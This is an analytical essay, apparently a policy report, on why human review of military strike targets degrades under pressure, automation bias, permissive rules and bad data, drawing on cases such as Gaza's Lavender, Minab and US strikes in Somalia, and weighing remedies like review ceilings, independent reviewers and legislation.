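Dropping two of the three checks makes wrong strikes 25 times as common, yet the cell will probably hear of none in the first year. A year with no reported errors is only about 1.6 times as likely with three checks as with one, so it is very weak evidence, but staff may take it as proof that the checks were unnecessary. If they drop the last check too, they will probably learn of an error within a year, but by then about 50 wrong strikes may have occurred.

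Even when someone sees the mistake at once, the information may not reach the people who could learn from it. After Baghuz, an Air Force lawyer, Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, ordered the aircrews to keep their video and reported a possible war crime. The unit that had ordered the strike made the only immediate assessment, and it found that few civilians had died. Korsak asked his superiors and Air Force investigators to act, and when that failed, he went to the inspector general. The official count of civilians killed by the coalition in Syria and Iraq in 2019 was 22, and it left out the Baghuz strikes.

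The Pentagon ordered a new inquiry after the newspaper published its findings. Human Rights Watch (2022) criticised the inquiry for lacking information from witnesses and defining combatants too loosely. Both faults make a wrong target harder to recognise. If investigators rely on the same video and definition as the strike cell, they are likely to repeat its judgment.

The Uruzgan strike shows that quick feedback is possible. Survivors surrendered to the aircraft overhead instead of running, and within 25 minutes observers had reported women and then children among the wreckage. They could see the victims because the drone had stayed overhead and the victims were in the open in daylight. After a strike on a house at night, the video may show only a collapsed roof.

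### Whether the staff knew

Vaughan argued against the amoral calculator model, in which managers knowingly break rules because they expect to gain more than they lose. The approval-threshold model similarly assumes that reviewers judge the evidence correctly but sign because refusing would be worse for them. In Vaughan's account, the reviewers have instead come to believe that the evidence is good enough.

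A penalty for wrong approvals might deter a reviewer who knows that the check is a formality, but it will have little effect on one who thinks the check is sound, so the two call for different remedies. Vaughan cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public organisations, only two of which contained evidence that anyone had carefully weighed costs and benefits. She accepts that some famous corporate cases did involve such calculation, including price-fixing by electrical equipment makers whose executives admitted that they knew it was illegal.

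An incentive can also work without careful calculation. A reviewer whose superior shouts about every delay may soon stop raising doubts, but could still know that the review has become useless. The real disagreement is therefore about what reviewers believe when they sign.

Testimony after a disaster is weak evidence of whether people believed a practice was normal, because those facing blame have a reason to say they did. Messages and notes from before the disaster are better evidence, and Vaughan's conclusions are persuasive largely because she had so many of them. Concealment is also evidence, because people who know that a practice breaks the rules may alter a record or avoid making one, whereas people who think it is normal write it down openly, as NASA's engineers did. An investigator could also ask whether staff checked more carefully when a mistake would have endangered their own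 troops. If they did, they knew what a proper check involved.

| Case | Evidence that staff believed in the practice | Evidence that they knew it was unsound | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Years of written analysis, and most engineers expected no catastrophe | Engineers objected the night before | Normalization |
| Black Hawks | The commander thought crews were tracking the helicopters | Helicopter pilots had complained | Normalization, with some reward for haste |
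| Uruzgan | Nobody on the recording suggested that the passengers were civilians | Staff argued away reports of children | Sincere belief, but little sign of gradual change |
| Talon Anvil | A former strike controller called such strikes ordinary | Colleagues objected, and a lawyer suspected false log entries | Disputed, with signs of knowledge |
| Lavender | A sample seemed to show that the software was accurate | An officer described the review as a rubber stamp | Knowledge, under orders |
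| Minab | An official said staff were confident in their intelligence | Commanders received warnings and approved the lists | Knowledge, unless warnings had become routine |

Talon Anvil is the hardest case to classify. Korsak warned his superiors that the unit seemed to be adding details to its strike log to justify a claim of self-defence. If he was right, somebody knew that the original reasons were too weak. Gene Tate, who examined the case for the inspector general's office, found two versions of the casualty report. In one, a lawyer and an operations officer from the task force wrote that the strike might have violated the law of war. Central Command's version did not include that opinion. At least two people inside the unit still recognised a possible violation, so the practice had not become normal to everyone. The inspector general's office disputes Tate's account of how it handled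 the case, and Central Command maintains that the strikes were lawful.

The available evidence on Minab does not show how officers treated flagged files before the war. If they had passed hundreds of them in earlier years without visible harm, Vaughan's account would fit much better. The incentive account would fit much better if officers normally sent flagged files back and stopped doing so only when Pentagon leaders demanded more targets.

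The two processes can also follow one another in the same cell. Staff who shorten a check under pressure know what they have left out. Their replacements may learn the shorter version on their first day, as new radar crews over Iraq learned from the experienced staff who flew with them, and may never find out that a longer one existed. Interviews could reveal this if investigators recorded when each person joined. The earliest staff would remember the longer check and who had asked them to shorten it, while later staff would describe the quick review as the full procedure.

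## Other explanations: individual bias, deliberate policy and bad data

Even if interviews showed that a targeting cell's reviews had grown shorter under pressure, its commanders could still blame a wrong strike on something else. The reviewers may have trusted the software too much, as people do in laboratory experiments without quotas. Senior leaders may have wanted the strikes that critics call failures of review. Or the target's file may have been so misleading that even the most careful officer would have approved the strike.

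### What the automation-bias experiments found

Decades of experiments support individual bias as an explanation. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students worked through 100 events in a flight simulation. Half of the students had a program that announced events and recommended responses. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the program failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. The program also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though the researchers had told them that the program could fail and that their other instruments were always right.

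These students underrated the program, guessing that its instructions were right about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. Overall, they handled more events correctly than the students without it, 89 out of 100 compared with 84.

Expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

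Some people defer because they think a machine cannot be wrong. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which participants tried to pick a terrorist out of a group. Without advice, almost nobody chose person C. When the researchers said that an AI had identified C, 35 percent chose C, and many justified the choice by saying that artificial intelligence does not make mistakes. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, also warns that a decision aid can act as a "moral buffer" for military users and weaken their sense of responsibility for the result.

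*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest study with a military task, found more moderate results. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to answer, then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. With AI advice, the predicted chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Switching includes accepting good advice, so these figures measure reliance rather than error.

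Horowitz and Kahn justified testing the public partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect military staff to perform such a task differently. *What is Human in Judgment?*, a later study by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), gives reason to expect a difference. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds where it was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

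Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1 percent. These rates are weaker evidence of distrust than they seem, because they include people who kept their first answer, and the number of trials suggests that many of those answers were already correct.

People can also err by distrusting a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the American warship *Vincennes*, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it. Individual psychology therefore does not push every reviewer towards the machine's answer.

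The cadets' low error rate probably understates the risk in a targeting cell. They committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a reviewer in a cell usually opens a file on a building already labelled a target. The radiologists and the NASA students, who had the machine's suggestion while they were deciding, followed it when it was wrong much more often. The cadet study also could not measure how often people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, a mistake some staff seem to have made with Maven before the Minab strike.

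### Why an institution can strengthen or weaken the bias

In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people relied less on an automated aid when they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. According to a thesis that reviews this research, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), accountable participants caught more of the events that the aid missed and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues had already found a similar effect with two groups of people in a simulated cockpit in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996).

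A smaller experiment used a task closer to targeting. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified combatants in a simulation with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

In these experiments, participants from the same pool relied on the same software to different degrees, depending on what they expected to answer for. A command decides what its reviewers answer for. Having to explain their mistakes gives them a reason to look past the machine's answer, which they lack if the command asks only how many files they finished. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* makes a similar argument about civilian offices, where productivity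 targets and scarce time turn scrutiny into routine acceptance. In a military example, Horowitz and Kahn attribute two fatal accidents with American Patriot missiles in 2003 partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

It also matters who asks for the explanation. Wilkins cites a review that found accountability usually works best when people learn of it before they decide and do not know who their audience will be. An analyst in a targeting cell knows the audience well. If the commander has been demanding more names, the analyst can prepare for the commander's questions by approving more names.

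Telling people that they are responsible for a decision may do little to make them check it. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) had 93 participants select personnel with the help of an AI system. Participants told that the system made errors clicked on the detailed data 22 times on average, compared with 12 in the control group. Those told only that they were responsible for the decision clicked 15 times, and across all the measures they did not check significantly more than the control group. An approving officer's signature records who is responsible, but it doesn't mean anyone will ask the officer to defend the file.

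What a command says about its software may also affect how much officers trust it. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested rather than still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human. Among comparable members of the public, the description had almost no effect. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good training, since well-tested systems deserve more trust. But the same habit would lead trained officers to trust a tool too much if a command overstated how well it had been tested. The 90 percent result from the Lavender sample may have had this effect in Gaza.

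None of these studies put a participant in a targeting cell, and analysts there could show either less automation bias than the participants did or more. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task, while the other four studies all used experts doing work like their own. The survey suggests that much of the measured bias may come from participants with no incentive to review the advice properly. If so, professional analysts should do better than students. But according to the institutional explanation, a quota destroys that incentive, so an analyst whose command rewards only speed may behave much like an online worker paid by the task.

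The West Point cadets had volunteered for a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit. In the easier rounds they had reference pictures that showed the right answer, and nobody was waiting for a target. Wilkins notes that the accountability experiments were also short, so nobody knows how long the effect would last in a war. The experiments are good evidence that pressure from an institution can change how much people rely on a machine, but we can't reliably infer from them how much it did so in any particular war.

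Automation bias still explains some things that pressure alone does not. The Israeli officer B. recalled that staff checked Lavender at first and stopped once they relied on it. Growing trust could produce that change even if their orders stayed the same. But B. also knew what kinds of errors the software made, so misplaced trust cannot be the whole explanation.

### A permissive rule can look like a failed review

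Some critics of the Gaza war deny that the review failed. They argue that leaders had decided to accept many more civilian deaths and a much wider definition of a target, and that the reviewers carried out that decision. Brian Merchant, a technology reporter, told +972 Magazine that the problem is "what the AI lets militaries do" rather than the AI itself, because militaries can use it to justify violence they already intended. The same article quotes the IDF spokesman Daniel Hagari, who said early in the war that the emphasis was "on what causes maximum damage".

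Fixed limits on civilian deaths could have made this policy part of every approval. RUSI cites allegations that the army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a low-ranking militant and more than 100 for a senior commander. It suggests that, with so many strikes, legal advice may have amounted to checking whether the predicted deaths were within the limit. Kahn and colleagues go further in a footnote, calling the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect" and attributing the use of Lavender to the confidence levels commanders had accepted. They rely on the Washington Post investigation, in which the shortest review lasted three minutes.

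An investigator has to compare the strike with the rule in force to tell a failed review from a permissive rule. Suppose the rule allows 20 civilian deaths for one militant, and a reviewer approves an attack on a real militant that kills 15 neighbours, as everyone expected. The review worked, and anyone who objects to the deaths has to object to the rule. If the man was actually a baker with a similar name, the review failed, because it approved a target that even this rule excluded.

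That second judgment changes if the command has also decided how many mistaken identities it will tolerate. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the army adopted Lavender's lists knowing that the software misidentified people in about 10 percent of cases. An officer who approved a wrong man under that order had complied with it. Officers also reportedly rejected women as targets, so they did enforce the minimal rule they had, which suggests that they would have enforced a stricter one if their commanders had set it.

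The IDF says its directives required an independent examination of every target. If they did, a 20-second check that the target was male did not meet the army's own standard. A permissive policy explains those approvals only if the directives in practice were looser than the ones the IDF describes.

Deliberate policy also does not easily explain why the standard changed from day to day. If leaders had settled in advance who counted as a target, the definition should not have depended on how many names were left. Yet B. described lowering the cut-off when the list ran short, which suggests that the demand for numbers was changing the rule. It is also possible that leaders had ordered a level of destruction, and that the pressure for targets was how the order reached the staff. Dated orders and messages could show whether the policy or the demand for targets came first. Without them, the two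 explanations are hard to separate in Gaza, because the people who set the tempo could also widen the rules.

If commanders want valid targets but have made approval a formality by counting the wrong thing, they have a reason to fix the process once they see the result. If they want the strikes they are getting, giving reviewers more time might spare the baker but would not protect the militant's 15 neighbours.

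### When the file itself is wrong

A reviewer can catch a wrong proposal only if the error leaves a trace somewhere the reviewer can look. If *v* is the share of wrong proposals that leave such a trace, and *r* is the share of those traces that the reviewer finds, then the reviewer catches a share *v* × *r* of all wrong proposals.

| Illustrative cell | Errors that leave a trace (*v*) | Traces the reviewer finds (*r*) | Errors caught |
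|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers, bad data | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Hurried reviewers, good data | 90% | 10% | 9% |

Both cells approve 91 percent of the wrong targets they receive, and would look the same to an outsider. More time would help the second cell a great deal, but at best it would let the first catch 10 percent of wrong targets instead of 9. The first cell's approval is close to nominal even though nobody has hurried its reviewers, and the remedy is better intelligence or access to more of it.

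An investigator could estimate *v* by giving experienced analysts old files and the same databases, but no deadline. The more of the known errors they catch, the more the original review was at fault rather than the data.

The review at Minab would probably fail this test, because ordinary satellite images showed a school and the databases flagged the record as old. In Belgrade, the databases confirmed the wrong address, so a reviewer who relied on them was unlikely to catch the error. But one officer had doubts, and a phone call to someone who knew the city might have resolved them. The value of *v* therefore depends on whether a command lets its reviewers check sources outside the file.

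Bad data can also make people defer more to an AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a September 2026 review, reports that users become more likely to accept an AI's answer as it gets harder to check. It cites a study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. An analyst who can't see the intercepted call behind a rating has little basis for questioning it.

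Software can repeat one labelling error many times, as Lavender may have done with civil defence workers. RUSI notes that armies can correct such errors by feeding the results of past strikes back into the model, but found no indication that the IDF was doing so. According to +972 Magazine, the army had even stopped assessing the damage after strikes on junior militants. The command therefore decided how much it would learn about labelling errors, whoever made them.

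### US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Most of the evidence on these rival explanations comes from single strikes or the testimony of a few people. In November 2026 the journalist Namir Shabibi compared four years of strikes in one country. The analysis appeared in The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) and was published by the monitoring group Airwars as *Maven's dawn* (2026).

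Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces, in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book on the project. This early version picked out people and vehicles in drone video, and long predated the system that staff now use to rank targets. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before that month with those in the two years after it. The first three rows and the last row below follow the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from its figures.

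| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 therefore came from the larger number of strikes and about 19 from the higher death rate per strike.

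The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and slightly more than one in five of 153 is about 32. If the risk had not changed, chance would produce a difference that large roughly one time in four. A few especially deadly strikes could also account for much of the death count, which includes only reported deaths.

The bigger difficulty is that the rules changed at almost the same time. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and the administration loosened both requirements. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes, the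 harm from each one, or both, even if software had no effect.

Because the rules changed before Maven arrived, the "before" period also includes months under both the strict and the looser rules. A better comparison would divide the strikes into three periods: before the new rules, between the new rules and Maven, and after Maven. If strikes and deaths rose in the middle period and then levelled off, policy would be the better explanation. If they rose again after December 2017, Maven would become a more plausible explanation, although the military might have needed several months to put the new rules into effect. A country where the rules changed but Maven was not introduced would make a useful comparison.

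Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. He also writes that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough strikes to draw significant conclusions, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. He concludes more firmly that no evidence supports the claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair, but the figures do not rule out the claim, since even more people might have died under the looser rules without Maven. Palantir, which joined the project after Google left in 2018, told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

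The early software was unreliable in places. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. Manson adds that the operational risks of a mistake there were lower. If reviewers saw the risks that way, they had less to fear from a wrong approval, whatever the software showed them.

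The Somali figures contain no information about the reviewers, such as how long they spent on a file or how many strikes they refused, or about whether a commander wanted a certain number. A strike in Syria illustrates what such figures can leave out. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A passenger named Barakat, who lost his right arm, said that he and the two friends killed beside him were farm labourers going home. The US military rejected his claim. Maven's detection of a vehicle was correct, but if Barakat's account is true, a person wrongly decided that its passengers were a threat.

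Repeating the analysis for recent years will be harder. US Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, though it counted at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the end of November (DeCamp, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, 2026).

### Which explanations each case needs

The rivals do not exclude one another, and most of the cases need more than one.

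| Case | Pressure for numbers or speed | Trust in software | Permissive policy | Bad data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedy Express, Vietnam | Needed | Ruled out | Contributed, through free-fire zones | Minor |
| Chinese embassy, Belgrade | Plausible | Ruled out | No sign | Needed |
| Uruzgan, Afghanistan | Weak, after almost four hours of watching | Ruled out | Contributed, through the wider meaning of "imminent" | Contributed, through misleading radio intercepts |
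| Somalia after 2017 | Unknown | Unknown | Likely | Unknown |
| Lavender, Gaza | Needed for the falling cut-off | Contributed | Needed | Contributed |
| Minab, Iran | Needed to explain why officers set warnings aside | Contributed for some staff | Contributed, through staff cuts | Needed |

Vietnam is the clearest case for the institutional explanation, since troops killed to raise a body count without any machine suggesting targets. The explanation does not cover every case, however. In Uruzgan, the clearest exception, the staff had time and no quota but still persuaded themselves to strike. The Belgrade and Minab strikes both depended on a wrong record, but someone also had to approve each target, and in both cases somebody had raised a doubt or a warning beforehand. In Gaza, there is good evidence for both the demand for targets and the permissive rules, but the public evidence does not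 show how many wrong approvals each of them caused.

Records from a single unit over time could settle much of this. An investigator would need the number of targets superiors demanded each month, the minutes each file stayed open, every refusal with its reason, and the dates on which the software or the rules changed. The most useful months would be those in which only the demand, only the software or only the rules changed. If review times and the share of errors caught fell when the demand rose, while the software and rules stayed the same, pressure from the institution would be the better explanation. If they fell when new software arrived while the demand stayed level, trust in the machine would be. A sudden change on the date of a new order would point to policy.

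Even within one unit, the refusal rate can stay the same while review gets worse. Suppose a cell receives 1,000 proposals a month, of which 50 are wrong, and refuses 40, all of them wrong. Its superiors then double their demand, and it receives 2,000 proposals, of which 200 are wrong, and refuses 80, again all wrong. The refusal rate is 4 percent in both months, but the share of errors the cell catches falls from 80 percent to 40 percent, and the number of wrong targets it approves rises from 10 a month to 120.

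## What could make approval real again, and who answers for the pace

A remedy for one cause of rubber-stamp approval may do nothing about another. More time, for example, would probably not have prevented the Uruzgan strike. No armed force is known to have tried the remedies below in a targeting cell and published the results. The evidence for them comes from police stops, cancer screening, hospital prescribing, factory pollution and airport security, where people also review many cases and seldom hear about their mistakes.

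### Taking the count out of the appraisal

An obvious remedy for a target quota is to stop rating a cell by how many targets it produces. New York's experience with police quotas suggests that easing the pressure for numbers helps, but that banning quotas may not ease it. State law had long forbidden commanders to punish officers who missed a quota of traffic tickets, and in 2010 legislators extended the ban to stops and arrests. Three years later, in *Floyd v. City of New York*, a federal judge found that superiors had pressed officers for more stops without regard to whether they were lawful.

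Stops peaked in 2011, when officers made about 686,000 by the New York Civil Liberties Union's count, and 12 percent of them led to an arrest or a summons. In 2015 officers reported about 23,000 stops, 20 percent of which led to one. Once officers no longer needed high stop counts, they seem to have dropped their weakest cases first. The comparison is imperfect because the city also elected a new mayor and came under court supervision, and a court-appointed monitor later found that officers had left some stops unrecorded.

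Abolishing a written quota would have changed little in Gaza, where none of the intelligence staff described one. To reduce the pressure for more targets, a command would have to keep the target count out of promotions, briefings and praise, and even then its commander would notice when the previous day's list was short. Approvers who work separately from the people who build the target files would also need a superior who has no interest in a longer list.

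### A ceiling on targets and an expiry date on intelligence

In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American laboratories were missing cervical cancers because they paid technicians by the slide and let them rush. Congress passed a law the next year, and federal rules now limit a technician to 100 slides a day over at least eight hours, or just under five minutes per slide. Laboratories must also re-examine at least 10 percent of the slides that technicians call normal.

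The limit weakened when laboratories began using scanners that pick out the parts of a slide worth viewing. Regulators counted a slide as half if a technician viewed only those parts, so the daily maximum rose to 200 slides and the time for each fell to less than two and a half minutes. The American Society of Cytopathology later advised laboratories with scanners to keep their average below 70 slides a day, because studies had found that faster technicians missed more abnormal cells.

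A targeting cell could adopt the same kind of ceiling. With a minimum of one hour per target, the earlier cell's 20 reviewers, working ten hours a day, could review 200 targets a day, or 160 if the command kept a fifth of their time free for bursts. A commander who wanted 1,000 a day would need 125 reviewers with the same hours and reserve, or would have to sign an order reducing the minimum.

The easiest way around such a ceiling is an exemption. Commanders would need one for self-defence, and Task Force 9 came to classify most of its strikes in Syria as self-defence. A command could also meet the ceiling on paper by counting untrained staff as reviewers, or by having reviewers leave files open while they do something else.

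An expiry date would deal with old intelligence more directly. The databases at Minab carried warnings, but officers approved the lists anyway. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors similarly overrode between 49 and 96 percent of computer alerts about drug safety.

A block works better than a warning, but it can also cause harm. In a trial that Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010, software at two Philadelphia hospitals placed a nearly complete block on some clinicians' orders for two drugs that are dangerous together. Clinicians who met the block abandoned the order 57 percent of the time, compared with 13.5 percent of the time for those who did not. The researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

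For targets, the software would take a building off the strike list once the latest image of it passed a set age, and put it back when an analyst had examined a new one. A launcher could escape while its file was locked, which is the military equivalent of the four patients. A named senior officer could therefore be allowed to override the lock, but only for one target at a time, since a blanket override would bring back the Minab problem. The software could also require analysts to attach a recent photograph, but it could not ensure that they had looked at it.

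### A right to refuse, and reviewers with a different boss

In the threshold model, a reviewer who faces an expected penalty of 1 for a wrong approval and 4 for a refusal approves any target more than 20 percent likely to be valid. Reducing the expected penalty for refusal to 0.25 raises that threshold to 80 percent. To get the same result through punishment alone, the command would have to make the expected penalty for a wrong approval 16 times as large, which is difficult when it investigates so few wrong approvals.

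A formal right to refuse can have no effect in practice. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had the authority to stop any job they thought unsafe. The rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people. In a survey weeks earlier, only about half of those interviewed said they could report a risky situation without reprisal, according to the *New York Times*.

The right to object would be stronger if an objection automatically held the strike and went to a second reviewer without the first reviewer's name. A higher commander could still overrule the objection in writing. The person who wants the strike would then have to produce the evidence for it, which is the burden of proof Vaughan favoured for shuttle launches. Reviewers might refuse almost everything if refusing had no consequences for them, so the second reviewer would need a deadline.

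The best evidence on reviewers outside the chain of command comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit. The factories then cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the auditors to report it accurately.

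The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the independent pay or the repeated measurements mattered more. It still resembles a targeting cell much more than most laboratory studies do, because the auditors were professionals whose clients wanted a particular answer.

US commanders can already ask outside intelligence agencies to vet a target. Requiring this for any building whose use might have changed would add many files to the agencies' queue. The outside reviewers also need their own sources. Orenstein (2026) points out in *When Intelligence Fails* that, at Minab, a legal review that relied on the Defense Intelligence Agency's label would not have exposed the error.

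### Planting known errors in the queue

Airport X-ray software adds pictures of guns and bombs to the images of real passengers' bags, then shows the screener whether they spotted the fake. This is done partly because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did.

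A command that doesn't know what share of errors its reviewers catch could estimate it by planting false targets. Suppose it planted 50 files with known errors in a month and reviewers stopped ten. The estimated catch rate would be 20 percent, and the true rate for errors of that kind would probably lie between about 11 and 33 percent. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a working review from a nominal one.

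Planting false target files is riskier than planting fake bombs in X-ray images, because a target file needs coordinates and somebody might be living there. The software would have to keep planted files off every list that reaches a pilot or a missile crew, and one failure could kill people. Staff might also learn to recognise the fakes, and spotting them reliably does not guarantee that staff will catch other kinds of threat. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, years after the planted images came into use. The investigators did not hide everything in bags, so the result is only partly a test of X-ray screening.

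Real mistakes would teach reviewers more, provided that the findings came back to them. After Minab, however, Central Command confined what investigators had learned to a handful of officers, according to CNN. American pilots can report their own errors to a system that NASA has run since 1976, separately from the regulator that could punish them. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, they usually avoid a penalty. A similar system for targeting would reduce the penalty reviewers expect for a wrong approval, which by itself would make them less careful. It would be worth having only if it revealed mistakes that the command would otherwise miss.

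### From Challenger to Columbia

NASA reformed its procedures after the Challenger accident and set up a new safety office at its headquarters. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing seven more astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit the wing during the launch and damaged its heat shielding.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, with which Vaughan worked, found that foam had come loose on more than 80 percent of the flights for which it had pictures. Because those shuttles had come home, managers had begun to treat foam as a maintenance problem. Engineers tried three times to get photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain any. As before Challenger, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, and they needed the photographs to do it.

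NASA was also working to deadlines again. It had committed to finishing a stage of the space station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screen saver that counted down to the date. The board also found that the safety staff got much of their funding from the programme they were supposed to check. An outside reviewer of targets would be in the same position if the commander who wanted the strikes controlled the reviewer's budget.

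### What the Pentagon built and then cut

NASA's reforms decayed over 17 years. The Pentagon's lasted less than three.

In August 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved an action plan for reducing civilian harm, after the Kabul drone strike and a series of press investigations. The plan created the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and placed specialists in the regional commands. Commands also had to guard against confirmation bias, for example by assigning staff to argue against the belief that a target was hostile. Allam reports that the plan called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. These measures addressed bad data, drift and the shortage of reviewers. The plan did not limit tempo, and the specialists could advise a commander but not veto a strike.

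The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, before commanders had tested most of it in a large war. Current and former officials, some of whom had helped to build it, told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. Nobody can isolate the effect of ending the programme, because the administration also let lower-ranking officers authorise lethal force and widened the categories of target at the same time.

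Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes a legal and policy framework that remained intact on paper while the resources behind it shrank drastically. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the military lacked the people and tools to follow its own policy. A commander could still say that the rules required protection for civilians, although hardly anyone remained to carry them out.

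### What Congress has proposed

At a hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, that human approval might not ensure control. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon, according to the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission cannot advance legislation. The main bills on the subject were already before Congress.

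Senators had introduced several of them in May and June. Adam Schiff's proposal would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and would require tests in settings with a realistic civilian presence. Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain or unusual outputs to a person for further review. Mark Kelly's would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions and would write a civilian harm office into law. Congress had done that for the Center of Excellence in 2022, but the Pentagon cut the center's staff anyway.

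The Senate's version of the annual defence bill draws on these proposals. It would require training in how to question and override a system's output, and a register of failures. The Pentagon would have to sort AI systems into two levels of risk and decide how much human judgment each level needs. These measures might weaken automation bias, but they would do little for a reviewer who doubts a file but has no time to check it, or who expects trouble for saying so.

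Just Security found in July that none of the proposed legislation dealt with the pace or scale of operations, or with how much time and independence a reviewer needs, and noted that the military tends to resist limits on pace or scale. The House and Senate normally agree on a joint text in December or January. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing questions for legislators to ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. Another good question would be how many targets are approved per reviewer hour, since the Pentagon could answer it without identifying any targets.

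### Who breaches the duty to verify

Suppose a commander orders 1,000 targets for tomorrow, which leaves the reviewers 12 minutes for each. One reviewer uses all 12 minutes well and still approves a school. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires doing everything feasible to verify a target, and this reviewer did so in the time allowed. Either nobody breached that duty, or the commander did by setting the pace.

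The wording of the article supports the second answer. It binds those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, and setting the number of targets and the deadline is part of planning. Orenstein, a retired Army lawyer, spreads the duty among the targeting officers, the lawyers and the approving commander. He adds that the related duty of constant care applies throughout planning, not only at approval. In 2000 a committee formed by the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's bombing and wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information on targets. A system that cannot evaluate targets as fast as the commander orders them hardly meets that description.

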